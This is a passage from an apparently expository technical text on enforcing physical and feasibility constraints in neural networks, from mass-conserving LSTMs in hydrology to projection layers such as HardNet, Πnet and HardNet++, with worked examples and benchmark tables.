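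Adding a corrector to a model trained without one can also increase errors. In a related group of emulators, switching on an energy corrector reduced one-day errors in pressure height by 4% and 32% in the two models trained with it. In two models trained without it, the corrector barely affected those errors and raised 30-day rain errors by 7% and 10%.

### A network that stores water

Hydrologists predict a river's flow from the rain over its basin. Their standard neural network is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and stores numbers in memory cells. An ordinary LSTM does not have to conserve water. *MC-LSTM* (Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) redesigns it so that each cell stores an amount of water and every gate moves water from one place to another.

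With c for the stored water and x for the day's rain, one step works as follows:

1. A softmax produces shares i that divide the rain among the cells.
2. A matrix R moves water between cells. A softmax makes each of its columns sum to one, so all the water that leaves one cell arrives in another or returns to the same one.
3. The water now in the cells is m = Rc + ix.
4. A sigmoid gives each cell a number o between 0 and 1. The amount o × m flows out, and (1 − o) × m stays for the next day.

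Suppose two cells hold 6 and 4 mm of water and 10 mm of rain falls. If the columns of R are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), redistribution gives 6.2 and 3.8 mm. Adding the rain in shares of 0.7 and 0.3 raises these to 13.2 and 6.8 mm. If the entries of o are 0.25 and 0.5, 6.7 mm flows out and 13.3 mm remains, which accounts for all 20 mm. The rows of R don't have to sum to one, unlike those of the doubly stochastic matrices in mHC, because water may collect in one cell.

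Temperature, sunlight and the basin's properties affect the gates but are not part of the water budget. Much of the rain evaporates or sinks into the ground, so some cells collect water that never counts as river flow.

MC-LSTM does best where conservation holds exactly. Hoedt and colleagues trained networks to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 100, then tested them on sequences of 1,000. MC-LSTM and an ordinary LSTM had similar errors at the original length, but on the longer sequences the mean squared error was 0.009 for MC-LSTM and 0.727 for the ordinary LSTM.

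Rivers gave a closer result. The team trained both networks on 10 years of data from 447 American basins and compared them with 10 traditional hydrological models. They measured accuracy by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the observed flow, so a perfect model scores 1. The table gives medians over the basins:

| Measure | LSTM | MC-LSTM | Traditional models |
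|---|---|---|---|
| Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.307 to 0.676 |
| Bias in the highest 2% of flows | −15.7% | −14.7% | −56.5% to −18.5% |
| Bias in the lowest 30% of flows | 36.3% | −24.7% | −74.8% to 37.4% |

The constraint slightly reduced overall accuracy but slightly improved predictions of peak flows, which matter for flood warnings. It also made the network's memory easier to interpret. In one basin, the water stored in a few memory cells closely followed a separate model's estimate of the snow on the ground, although the network had received no snow data.

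In the later paper *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues did not find the same advantage for floods. Both networks remained relatively accurate for rare floods, even when the training period contained none, but the mass constraint reduced accuracy during those events.

### When the measurements break the law

Water is conserved in a real basin, but the measurements may not balance. Suppose 100 mm of rain falls, 60 mm reaches the river and 40 mm evaporates. If the measured rainfall is 120 mm, MC-LSTM can still predict 60 mm of flow by sending the other 60 mm to its collector cells, but the implied evaporation is then 20 mm too high. If wind blows rain past the gauge and the measured rainfall is only 50 mm, MC-LSTM cannot keep predicting 60 mm of flow for long. An ordinary LSTM could learn to predict 60 mm in either case, by multiplying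 the measured rainfall by 0.5 in the first and 1.2 in the second.

An MC-LSTM with collectors therefore sets only an upper limit on the flow. *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems*, an early description of the design, presents this looseness as deliberate, because all data contain errors and real systems have unmeasured gains and losses.

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that such errors might explain why neural networks outperform traditional models, which must balance the budget even when the data don't. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested the idea with two rainfall datasets that disagree about the long-term totals. Daymet shows more rain than NLDAS in much of the eastern United States, and the results suggest that Daymet is too high. The team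 gave each dataset to an LSTM, an MC-LSTM and the Sacramento model, a traditional one, for 530 basins:

| Rainfall data | Measure | LSTM | MC-LSTM | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Daymet | Bias in average flow (0 is best) | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| NLDAS | Bias in average flow (0 is best) | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

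With Daymet, MC-LSTM's efficiency was 0.01 lower than the ordinary LSTM's, while the Sacramento model's was 0.12 lower. MC-LSTM and the Sacramento model both conserve mass, so most of the Sacramento model's shortfall must come from its other assumptions. It passed the excess rain in Daymet straight into river flow, whereas MC-LSTM had collectors to absorb it.

Both networks did better with Daymet than with NLDAS, despite the bias. A consistent error does little harm to a model that can learn it, and Daymet apparently contains more useful information about when and where rain falls.

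Frame and colleagues conclude that conservation is generally harmful for predicting river flow, but their evidence is weaker than their evidence against Beven's explanation. By the Kling–Gupta efficiency, another common score, the ordinary LSTM did better in 323 basins and MC-LSTM in 208 with Daymet data, while MC-LSTM did better in 282 and the ordinary LSTM in 249 with NLDAS data. The ordinary LSTM's predictions carried slightly more information about the observed flow with both datasets. As they note, the two networks also differ in ways other than conservation, so the small gap between them is an upper limit on the harm from conservation.

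Other studies disagree about whether an ordinary LSTM learns to conserve water by itself. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) found that its network balanced runoff and river flow over nine years about as well as the observations and a physical model did. In *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021), the network converted only 17% to 39% of rain into river flow, when the true figure was about 87%. Differences in the amount of training data may explain part of this gap, since a network trained on hundreds of basins is exposed to many more combinations of rain and flow. *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, a later comparison of LSTM and MC-LSTM on the same American data, reports that there is still no consensus.

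A designer who wants an exact budget can also add the missing water to the model. *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023) gives its network a gate for water that enters or leaves the basin unobserved. For one year of data, this raised the model's skill score from 0.30 to 0.71, mainly by improving its predictions of low flows. Another version learns a correction to the recorded rainfall. It added water on days with more than about 130 mm of recorded rain, which would make sense if gauges miss part of the heaviest rain. The budget remains exact in both versions, but it includes a learned term that could also compensate for the model's other errors.

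The training targets for climate emulators have a similar problem. *WIND* (2026) notes that most AI weather models do not enforce conservation laws, partly because they learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that doesn't strictly conserve mass or energy. ERA5's makers repeatedly adjust a simulation to fit new observations, and each adjustment can add or remove air, water or heat.

If n target values miss a required sum by d, any output that obeys the sum condition has a total squared error of at least d²/n. When d varies randomly around zero, the constraint helps by averaging out noise. When d always has the same sign, an unconstrained network will learn the bias and score better against the biased data, even if the constrained network is closer to the real atmosphere. Testing against those data cannot show which network is more accurate.

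Enforcing a conservation law exactly is easier to justify when a model takes its own output as input. A river forecast can end at the gauge, so water that the model loses there affects nothing else. In a simulation of the whole Earth, the same loss removes water from the oceans and atmosphere at every step. Frame and colleagues consider strict conservation necessary in such simulations, despite their verdict on river forecasts. They give the extreme example of a simulation that ends up with no water at all.

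## Inequalities and nonlinear constraints

Conservation laws fix totals, but many constraints only set limits. A land share cannot be negative, a motor has a maximum force, and a power line can carry only so much power. Limits are harder to build in than equalities because the correction depends on which limits the raw output violates, and correcting one violation can cause another. For example, if land shares sum to one and one of them is negative, raising it to zero pushes the sum above one.

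### Limits on a single output

A limit on one output needs only a suitable final function. To keep y between l and u, a designer can use

y = l + (u − l)·σ(z),

where z is the logit and σ is the sigmoid. For a robot whose speed must stay between 0 and 2 metres per second, a logit of 1.1 gives a speed of 1.5. The output never quite reaches either limit, and its slope shrinks towards zero close to them, as softmax's does near the corners of the simplex.

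ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise, is the projection onto the non-negative numbers. It can return an exact zero, but its slope is zero for every negative z, so a network that wrongly returns zero gets no correction from that example. Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), always has a positive value and a positive slope. It can also keep outputs in order, for example when a network predicts the lower end of a range and adds a softplus to get the upper end.

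### HardNet's formula

These functions handle each output separately, so they cannot enforce a limit on a combination of outputs. Suppose the forest and cropland shares of a pixel may sum to at most one, and the network returns 0.9 and 0.4. For a single limit a·y ≤ b, the nearest permitted point is

y − a·ReLU(a·y − b) / ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Here a is (1, 1), the excess is 0.3 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the layer subtracts 0.15 from each share and returns 0.75 and 0.25. If the sum is already below one, the ReLU is zero and nothing changes.

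Min and Azizan (2024) extended this formula in *HardNet* to several limits of the form b_l ≤ Ay ≤ b_u, all of which may depend on the input:

HardNet(y) = y + A⁺[ReLU(b_l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − b_u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

The bracket lists how much each row of Ay must change to return to its range. Since A times A⁺ is the identity matrix, the correction changes each row by exactly that amount, without iteration. Combinations outside their range move to the nearest bound, and those already within range keep their values.

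Because HardNet keeps those values, it doesn't always return the nearest permitted point. For example, suppose a second limit caps forest at 0.7, and the raw shares are 0.65 for forest and 0.5 for cropland. HardNet leaves forest at 0.65, because that is within the cap, and takes the whole excess of 0.15 from cropland, which falls to 0.35. The nearest permitted point is 0.575 for forest and 0.425 for cropland.

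Min and Azizan tested whether such a layer helps where there are no data. They trained networks on 50 points of a curve between −1.2 and 1.2, then measured the squared error between −2 and 2. The error was 1.85 for an ordinary network, 2.36 with a penalty term and 0.16 with HardNet. The limits were close to the true curve in places, so they supplied much of the missing information. When the training points covered the whole range, the errors were 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 respectively, and HardNet's remaining advantage was that it never broke a limit.

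### More limits than outputs

The matrix AAᵀ has an inverse only if the rows of A are independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. A therefore cannot have more rows than there are outputs, which rules out some common constraints. For example, requiring two outputs, forest and cropland, to be non-negative and to sum to at most one takes three rows: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Constraining outputs to the probability simplex always takes one more row than there are outputs.

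A more general pseudoinverse exists for dependent rows, but the formula still fails to enforce the constraints. For the raw shares 0.9 and 0.4, the layer would have to lower the sum by 0.3 while keeping both shares unchanged, which is impossible. The pseudoinverse gives the least-squares compromise, 0.8 and 0.3, which still sums to 1.1.

CAffNet, by Zhao and colleagues, handles any number of linear limits by trying subsets of them. It treats each subset, of at most as many limits as there are outputs, as a set of equalities and projects the raw output onto it. Then it discards the candidates that break any limit and returns the one closest to the raw output. For raw shares of 1.3 and 0.1 there are six subsets:

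| Limits treated as equalities | Candidate | Permitted | Distance from raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest = 0 | (0, 0.1) | Yes | 1.30 |
| Cropland = 0 | (1.3, 0) | No | |
| Sum = 1 | (1.1, −0.1) | No | |
| Forest = 0 and cropland = 0 | (0, 0) | Yes | 1.30 |
| Forest = 0 and sum = 1 | (0, 1) | Yes | 1.58 |
| Cropland = 0 and sum = 1 | (1, 0) | Yes | 0.32 |

The layer returns (1, 0). If the feasible set isn't empty, at least one candidate satisfies all the limits, because some subset of the limits determines a corner of the set, or an edge or face that lies wholly inside it.

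CAffNet also has a second network, whose output moves each candidate along the surface that its equalities define. Training can then lead to a better point on an edge than the nearest one. However, the final output can jump as the raw output crosses a limit, because CAffNet leaves a permitted raw output unchanged but moves one just outside along the limit as well as onto it.

The bigger drawback is the number of subsets. Twenty limits on ten outputs give 616,665 of them, so the method suits problems with few limits.

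### Layers that solve an optimization problem

With many limits, it takes less computation to search for the nearest permitted point step by step. The layer then solves a small optimization problem every time the network produces an output. Πnet, from Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), splits the constraints into two groups, equalities and limits on single numbers, each of which defines a set that is easy to project onto. A limit on a combination Cy fits this scheme if one adds a variable v, the equality v = Cy and limits on v.

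The layer then runs the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, a standard method for finding the best point in the overlap of two sets. It keeps a working point s, which can start at the raw output. With the simplest settings, each round has three steps:

1. Find z, the nearest point to s that satisfies the equalities.
2. Reflect s through z to get 2z − s, average that with the raw output, and move any entry that is outside its limits to the nearest limit. Call the result t.
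3. Add t − z to s.

For the raw shares 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05, which must be non-negative and sum to one, z develops as follows:

| Round | Forest | Cropland | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.683 | 0.383 | −0.067 |
| 2 | 0.661 | 0.361 | −0.022 |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.354 | −0.007 |
| 4 | 0.651 | 0.351 | −0.002 |
| Limit | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0 |

The shares sum to one in every round, and the negative water share shrinks to a third of its previous size each time. Sparsemax computes the same answer by sorting, without iterating, but only for the simplex.

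For linear constraints, the algorithm converges whenever some point satisfies all of them, and the error eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. If some constraints are curved but convex, such as a maximum length for a vector, convergence also requires a feasible point strictly inside the curved ones, and the error may shrink only in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

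### Implicit differentiation

Training requires the derivative of the final output with respect to the raw output. Implicit differentiation computes it from the end result alone, while tracing it back through every round would require storing them all. At convergence, another round leaves s unchanged, and differentiating that condition gives the derivative.

In the example, each round replaces the water entry s₃ with (s₃ + y₁ + y₂ − 1)/3, where y₁ and y₂ are the raw forest and cropland outputs. The entry settles at 0.15, where another round leaves it unchanged, so s₃ = (s₃ + y₁ + y₂ − 1)/3. Differentiating both sides with respect to y₁ gives d = (d + 1)/3, where d is the slope of the settled value, so d = 1/2. Tracing the slope back through the rounds gives 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …, which approaches the same 1/2.

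With many variables, write one round as s = Φ(s, y). The matrix D of slopes then satisfies

(I − ∂Φ/∂s)·D = ∂Φ/∂y.

Πnet computes only the product of D with the gradient of the loss, rather than D in full. It does this by solving one linear system with an iterative solver, which takes at most 25 steps by default. The result is approximate because the solver stops early and the last s hasn't fully converged. Grontas and colleagues compared the result with slopes they measured by changing the inputs slightly, and the discrepancy fell quickly as the solver took more steps. The projection has no unique slope at a few points, such as where a limit is just about to take effect, but training rarely reaches exactly such a point.

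### Speed and accuracy

Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on a family of optimization problems with a wavy, non-convex objective and linear constraints. The small version has 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large version has ten times as many of each. They compared it with IPOPT, a standard solver, with the same network ending in a general-purpose optimization layer from the JAXopt library, and with DC3, a 2021 method that completes the equalities and then takes a few gradient steps to reduce the violation of the inequalities. The table gives median times in seconds:

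| Method | Small, one problem | Small, 1,024 problems | Large, one problem | Large, 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | 0.033 | 41.7 | 10.2 | 10,720 |
| JAXopt layer | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.058 | 19.4 |
| DC3 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| Πnet | 0.0056 | 0.013 | 0.0063 | 0.28 |

A solution counted as optimal if its largest constraint violation was at most 0.001 and its objective was within 5% of IPOPT's. Πnet met both thresholds by a margin on the vast majority of problems. DC3 was faster, but on the large problems its violations and objective gaps were too big for its solutions to be useful. In a separate test on the small problems, Πnet reached an average objective gap of 0.35% after four seconds of training, with a violation that rounds to zero at five decimal places. An older general-purpose layer, cvxpylayers, needed about ten minutes to get equally close.

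The roughly 38,000-fold speed-up over IPOPT on the large batch overstates the network's advantage. IPOPT's batch times are about 1,024 times its single-problem times, which is consistent with solving the problems one after another, whereas the network solved them together on a graphics card. For a single large problem, the speed-up is about 1,600-fold. On small convex problems, a specialized solver, OSQP, was faster than Πnet, taking 0.0006 seconds compared with 0.0055. A network like this is most useful for solving thousands of similar problems.

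The layer's speed also depends on whether the constraint equations are rescaled beforehand. On the large problems, the layer worked with 50 rounds after rescaling, whereas the automatic tuning procedure chose 350 without it.

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on problems of the small type, which have as many constraint rows as outputs, the most HardNet can handle. The solver IPOPT reached an average objective of −14.28, where lower is better. HardNet reached −14.10 and violated no constraints, while a network trained with a penalty reached −13.13 and missed every equality, by 0.1 on average. HardNet took 17 times as long to train as the penalty network.

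### Training through the layer or adding it later

Πnet's average gap on the small problems was about ten times larger when the team added the projection only at test time. They attribute the difference to the network learning to anticipate the projection. They also point out that the projection leaves the main network unchanged, so a designer can keep the best available architecture.

HardNet's robot experiment points the same way. A wheeled robot had to reach a target cheaply without hitting two obstacles. A safety rule limits how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle, and in any given position this amounts to a linear limit on the controls. The table shows the average cost of a trip and the largest violation, accumulated along the path:

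| Controller | Cost | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed controller with a projection added | 948 | 0 |
| Network without constraints | 422 | 158 |
| Network with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 |
| Network trained through HardNet | 519 | 0 |

HardNet's control cost was slightly more than half that of the other safe controller. Part of that gain must come from training itself, because the other controller was designed by hand and not trained to lower the cost. It would have been fairer to also compare HardNet with a network trained without the layer and then corrected to satisfy the constraints, but the table doesn't include one.

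It is sometimes better to start training without the layer. For the optimization problems, Min and Azizan left it out for the first 100 passes through the data. This warm start can bring the raw outputs close to the feasible set before the layer is added.

### Universal approximation with constraints

Min and Azizan prove that if a family of networks can approximate any continuous function, then the same networks followed by the HardNet layer can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the limits. The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a closed and bounded set, that A changes continuously with the input, and that, for every input, the rows of A are independent and the limits are compatible.

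The proof shows that the layer cannot magnify errors without bound. Let f be the target value and y the raw output for some input. Because f satisfies the limits, y can break them by no more than the size of A(y − f), which is at most ‖A‖ times the error ‖y − f‖. Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. The correction multiplies this violation by A⁺, so it moves the output by at most ‖A⁺‖·‖A‖ times the error. Allowing for upper and lower limits gives

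‖f − HardNet(y)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖·‖A‖)·‖f − y‖.

The factor in front has a maximum over all inputs, so making the raw error small enough makes the final error as small as one likes. For a true projection onto a convex set, the factor is 1, because the permitted point nearest to y is never further from f than y is.

HardNet's factor can be large when two rows are almost the same. For example, with the limits y₁ ≤ 0.5 and y₁ + 0.01y₂ ≤ 0.5, the raw output (0.49, 2) satisfies the first limit and exceeds the second by only 0.01. HardNet keeps y₁ at 0.49, so it has to lower y₂ from 2 to 1, even though the nearest permitted point is about 0.01 away. The theorem still applies, but the raw network would have to be extremely accurate.

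### How a projection erases gradients

The layer can also keep gradient descent from finding the right weights. Suppose the two shares must again sum to at most one, and the correct answer for a pixel is 0.5 forest and 0.2 cropland, with the rest under something else. If the raw outputs sum to more than one, the layer returns shares that sum to exactly one. Raising or lowering both raw outputs by the same small amount doesn't change those shares, so the loss has no slope in that direction. Training can only raise one share by lowering the other. It stops at 0.65 forest and 0.35 cropland, where both shares are 0.15 too high and the loss would fall only if both came down together, a change that the layer cancels.

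If a HardNet layer has as many limits as outputs and the raw output breaks all of them, the layer's slope is zero in every direction. Min and Azizan reproduced a milder case with a tiny network and one training example. At a learning rate of 0.01, the network got stuck on the boundary, although the target was strictly inside. It escaped when they raised the learning rate to 0.1 or added a second example whose gradient moved the shared weights. They expect the problem to be rare with ordinary batches of data. Penalizing the raw output's violations is a more direct remedy because it pulls the raw output back within the limits, where the layer leaves it unchanged.

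### Moving along a ray

Radial methods avoid the search for the nearest point, and one version also avoids the loss of gradient. They need a point c that is safely inside the feasible set. For two shares that must be non-negative and sum to at most one, c could be (0.25, 0.25). The line from c to the raw output (0.9, 0.4) crosses the boundary 62.5% of the way along, at about (0.66, 0.34), and the layer returns that crossing point. RAYEN, a 2023 method, works like this for several kinds of convex constraints. It needs no iterations, but moving the raw output further out along the ray doesn't change the layer's output, so the gradient in that direction is still lost.

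*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* instead maps all raw outputs into the interior, each to a different point. In a simple map of this kind, g is the raw output's distance from c divided by the distance from c to the boundary in the same direction, and the final output lies g/(1 + g) of the way from c to the boundary. In the example, g is 1.6 and the final output is (0.50, 0.31). Doubling the raw output's distance from c gives (0.56, 0.32). Every change in the raw output now changes the final output, though by less the further the raw output is from c. The final output never reaches the boundary exactly, which is a disadvantage in optimization problems, where the best answer is often on the boundary.

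Both versions are hard to use when the feasible set changes with the input, because each set needs its own interior point. Before training, the designer can instead derive a decision rule, which is a simple formula, often linear, and prove that it gives a permitted output for every possible input. Suppose two outputs must be non-negative and sum to at most x, the amount of water available. The rule "a third of x each" always satisfies this. If x is 1.2, the rule gives (0.4, 0.4). If the network returns (0.9, 0.6), which exceeds the limit, mixing 57% of its answer with 43% of the rule's gives (0.69, 0.51), which sums to 1.2.

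The mixture takes very little computation. Finding the rule is harder, since a linear one may not exist even if every input has some permitted output. The quality of the result also depends on the rule, because the mixture moves the output towards the rule's output even when that output is poor.

### Linearizing a curved constraint again and again

All the methods so far need constraints that are linear or at least convex, but many physical laws are neither. The usual approach is to replace the constraint with its tangent at the current point, correct the output to satisfy the tangent, and repeat from the new point.

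Suppose a velocity with components y₁ and y₂ has a maximum speed of 1, so y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1. This limit is convex, but the procedure is the same for nonconvex limits. The raw output (1.2, 0.9) has a sum of squares of 2.25, which is 1.25 too high. The slopes of y₁² + y₂² at that point are J = (2.4, 1.8), whose squares sum to 9. Subtracting J·1.25/9 from the output gives (0.867, 0.65) and lowers the sum of squares to 1.174. Two more rounds bring it to 1.006 and then 1.00001.

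ENFORCE, which Lastrucci and Schweidtmann introduced in 2025, works like this for nonlinear equalities and doesn't handle inequalities. HardNet++, by Goertzen and colleagues, handles both. Applying HardNet's formula to the tangents can fail, because HardNet keeps every satisfied combination at its current value, and with curved limits this can block the way to the feasible set. HardNet++ therefore adds a damping term ε:

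y_new = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r,

where r lists the current violations and J the slopes of all the constraints, including those that hold. The damping lets satisfied combinations change a little. It also makes the matrix invertible even if there are more constraints than outputs, and it keeps the steps short, which matters because the tangent is accurate only nearby.

Goertzen and colleagues prove that half the sum of the squared violations shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round, under these conditions:

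- The slope of that quantity changes at a limited rate, L.
- Its slope never vanishes while a violation remains.
- The constraints themselves change at a limited rate.
- ε is larger than L/2.

The second condition needs particular care. For example, if a robot must stay out of an elliptical obstacle, a planned position at the obstacle's exact centre violates the constraint, but the constraint function has zero gradient there, so the correction has no direction in which to move the position.

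Meeting the last condition slows convergence. For the speed limit, with raw speeds up to 1.5, L is 11.5. With ε = 6, each round near the boundary removes only about 40% of the violation, whereas the undamped rounds above each removed over 95%, starting with the second.

In their experiment, a network planned ten steps of a robot's path around an obstacle, with 50 outputs and 80 constraints. They ran 500 rounds with ε = 0.3 and tested 100 starting positions:

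| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap to the best plan | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Largest violation, equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Largest violation, control limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation, obstacle | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ found much better plans and usually violated the constraints only slightly, but an error of 0.058 in the equations of motion is too large to be rounding error. DC3 satisfies those equations exactly because it uses completion, computing the later positions from the controls. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment. One of the equations sets the new heading equal to the old heading plus the turn, which alone makes L at least 2, so the theorem would require ε above 1. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a smaller ε evidently worked reasonably well.

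### Solving the optimality conditions

Repeated linearization finds a permitted point, but not necessarily the nearest one. To find the nearest, a layer can solve the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to inequalities. For a raw output y, an equality h(z) = 0 and a limit g(z) ≤ 0, the conditions for the final output z are

z − y + λ∇h(z) + μ∇g(z) = 0, h(z) = 0, g(z) ≤ 0, μ ≥ 0 and μ·g(z) = 0,

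where ∇ denotes the slopes. The last equation says that a limit either has a multiplier of zero, and so no influence, or holds exactly at its bound. The network by Iftakher and colleagues that met its distillation constraints to about 0.0000001 ends in a layer of this kind, which solves the conditions with Newton's method.

Newton's method converges very fast from a good starting point but may fail from a bad one. If the feasible set is non-convex, the optimality conditions can also hold at a point other than the nearest one. For example, if z must lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin and the raw output is (0.2, 0), the conditions hold at both the nearest point on the circle, (1, 0), and the furthest, (−1, 0).

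### Leaving out inactive limits

Each HardNet++ round solves a linear system that includes every constraint, which takes a lot of computation for large problems. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (Goertzen, Bae and Azizan, 2026) describes a version that temporarily drops limits satisfied by a wide margin. Each round keeps all equalities, all violated limits, and any limit whose margin is less than a fraction δ of half its permitted range. Since the method never drops a violated limit, the earlier convergence theorem still holds.

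They tested it on a standard model of a power grid with 118 connection points. The network receives the demand at each point and returns generator outputs and voltages, 344 numbers that have to satisfy 835 constraints. Of these, 372 are limits on the flow through power lines, the only ones they screened. IPOPT solved the same 200 test cases for comparison:

| Version | Flow limits kept per round | Average cost compared with IPOPT | Time per case |
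|---|---|---|---|
| 500 rounds, all limits | 372 | +0.20% | 34.4 ms |
| 100 rounds, all limits | 372 | −2.94% | 7.5 ms |
| 100 rounds, δ = 0.2 | 21.5 | +0.18% | 6.1 ms |

The second row is the worst result, although it looks like the best. Its plans were cheaper than IPOPT's in all 200 cases because they broke the constraints. The screened version's violations were comparable to those of the 500-round version, which were at most 0.0022 for equalities and 0.026 for inequalities.

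Most of the time saved comes from needing fewer rounds, since dropping 94% of the flow limits made each round only about a fifth faster. Limits that are far from binding apparently hold back the corrections. But a version that ignored every satisfied limit produced solutions that cost 2.11% more than IPOPT's after 500 rounds, probably because its corrections moved cheap generators away from their maximum output. IPOPT took 11.4 seconds per case, though it ran on two processor cores rather than a graphics card.

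Screening can give slightly different outputs for the same input, depending on which other inputs are in the batch. This happens because the program runs many cases together and keeps a limit for the whole batch if any case needs it. Goertzen, Bae and Azizan prove that the difference is small when the raw output is already close to a permitted target. Running each case alone removes the difference.

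They also prove universal approximation for any fixed number of rounds. Under the stronger conditions of the convergence theorem, the factor by which the rounds can magnify the raw network's error doesn't grow as more rounds are added. They acknowledge that these conditions don't directly cover the power-grid problem.

### Correcting a simulation after every step

Some climate emulators correct their fields after every step to keep small violations from building up, and other learned simulations can use a projection in the same way. Violations can build up even if a network perfectly predicts the velocity of a satellite on a circular orbit of radius 1, because the program advances the satellite in straight steps of length 0.1. Each step follows a tangent and multiplies the distance from the centre by √1.01, about 1.005. If the network gives the velocity that keeps an object circling at whatever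 distance it has reached, the radius is 1.64 after 100 steps and about 145 after 1,000.

Dividing the position by its length after each step keeps the satellite on the circle of radius 1. But each step turns the satellite by 0.0997 radians instead of 0.1, so after 1,000 steps it is 19 degrees behind its true position. The projection removes only the part of the error that violates the constraint. The rest still accumulates, and it is harder to notice because the orbit has the right shape.

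### Empty feasible sets and early stopping

No layer can satisfy limits that contradict each other. HardNet's limits cannot conflict as long as each lower limit is below its upper limit, because its constraint rows are independent and can take any combination of values. Limits on dependent rows can conflict, as when the output must have at least 0.6 forest, at least 0.5 cropland and a sum of at most one.

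The methods fail in different ways. CAffNet has no permitted candidate to return. Πnet's rounds have no point to converge to, so its output depends on when they stop. HardNet++ converges to the point with the smallest sum of squared violations, about 0.57 and 0.47, which breaks all three limits by 0.03. For Πnet and HardNet++, the output itself does not indicate the failure. Grontas and colleagues constructed their benchmark so that every problem had a solution, but real demands are not guaranteed to have one.

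Stopping early has a similar effect on problems that do have a solution. Grontas and colleagues trained a network with 50 rounds and then varied the number at test time. Extra rounds lowered the violation and left the objective gap unchanged. Somewhat fewer rounds were often acceptable, but with only two, the output was no longer close to the projection and both measures got worse. A program that uses an iterative layer should therefore compute the violation of each final output, which takes far less work than running the layer. If the violation exceeds the tolerance, the program can run more rounds. If that doesn't help, it can pass the case to a conventional solver that can report when no solution exists.

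## Constraints on how the output may depend on the input

Some conditions link the outputs for different inputs, such as the rule that a pixel's water share must not rise with its near-infrared brightness. A layer that corrects one output at a time cannot enforce these conditions, so designers guarantee them by restricting what goes into the network, placing the network inside a fixed formula, or restricting its weights.

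### Choosing the inputs

If the output is allowed to depend on a variable, but only in a certain way, withholding the variable is too strict. The designer can instead replace it with quantities that carry only the permitted information.

Suppose a network predicts electricity demand from the time of day. If it receives the time t as a number from 0 to 24, it can return different answers for 0 and 24, which are the same moment. If it receives sin(2πt/24) and cos(2πt/24) instead, its inputs are the same at both times, so its output repeats every 24 hours whatever its weights. It needs both numbers because the sine alone is 0.5 at both 2:00 and 10:00. Together they distinguish every time of day, so the network can still represent any daily pattern. Adding the sines and cosines of two or three times the angle makes rapid changes easier to learn, but only whole multiples keep the output repeating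 every 24 hours.

Giving a network the distances between points instead of their coordinates makes its output independent of rotation. For example, the energy of an isolated water molecule depends on its shape but not on its position or orientation. Its three atoms have nine coordinates, which change when the molecule turns, but only three distances, which don't: about 0.96, 0.96 and 1.51 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A network that receives only these distances returns the same energy for every orientation.

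Distances are also the same for a molecule and its mirror image. This doesn't matter for predicting energy, which is equal for both, but a network that uses only distances can't predict which way a molecule rotates polarized light. Large molecules have too many pairs of atoms to use every distance, and the distances from an atom to its close neighbours don't determine the angles between them. GemNet-OC therefore also uses angles, including the twist between four atoms. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) compares it with other networks.

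### Fixed values at a boundary

Physics-informed networks usually penalize errors at the edges of a region. Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis, in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations* (1998), built the edge values into the function instead. If a function must equal a at x = 0 and b at x = 1, they write it as

f(x) = a + (b − a)x + x(1 − x)N(x),

where N is any neural network. The factor x(1 − x) is zero at both ends, so N has no effect there. For a metal rod held at 20 °C at one end and 80 °C at the other, the formula is 20 + 60x + x(1 − x)N(x). If N returns 40 in the middle, the temperature there is 50 + 0.25 × 40 = 60 °C. Retraining N can change that value but not the 20 and the 80.

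This form can represent almost any temperature curve T that meets the end conditions. To reproduce T, the network N must equal (T(x) − 20 − 60x) / (x(1 − x)), which stays finite as long as T has finite slopes at the ends. If T behaves like 20 + √x near x = 0, its slope there is infinite, so the required N grows without limit and the network can only approximate the curve.

Similar formulas fix slopes. The function a + sx + x²N(x) has the value a and the slope s at 0. To fix the value a at 0 and the slope s at 1, one can use

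f(x) = a + sx + x(N(x) − N(1) − N′(1)).

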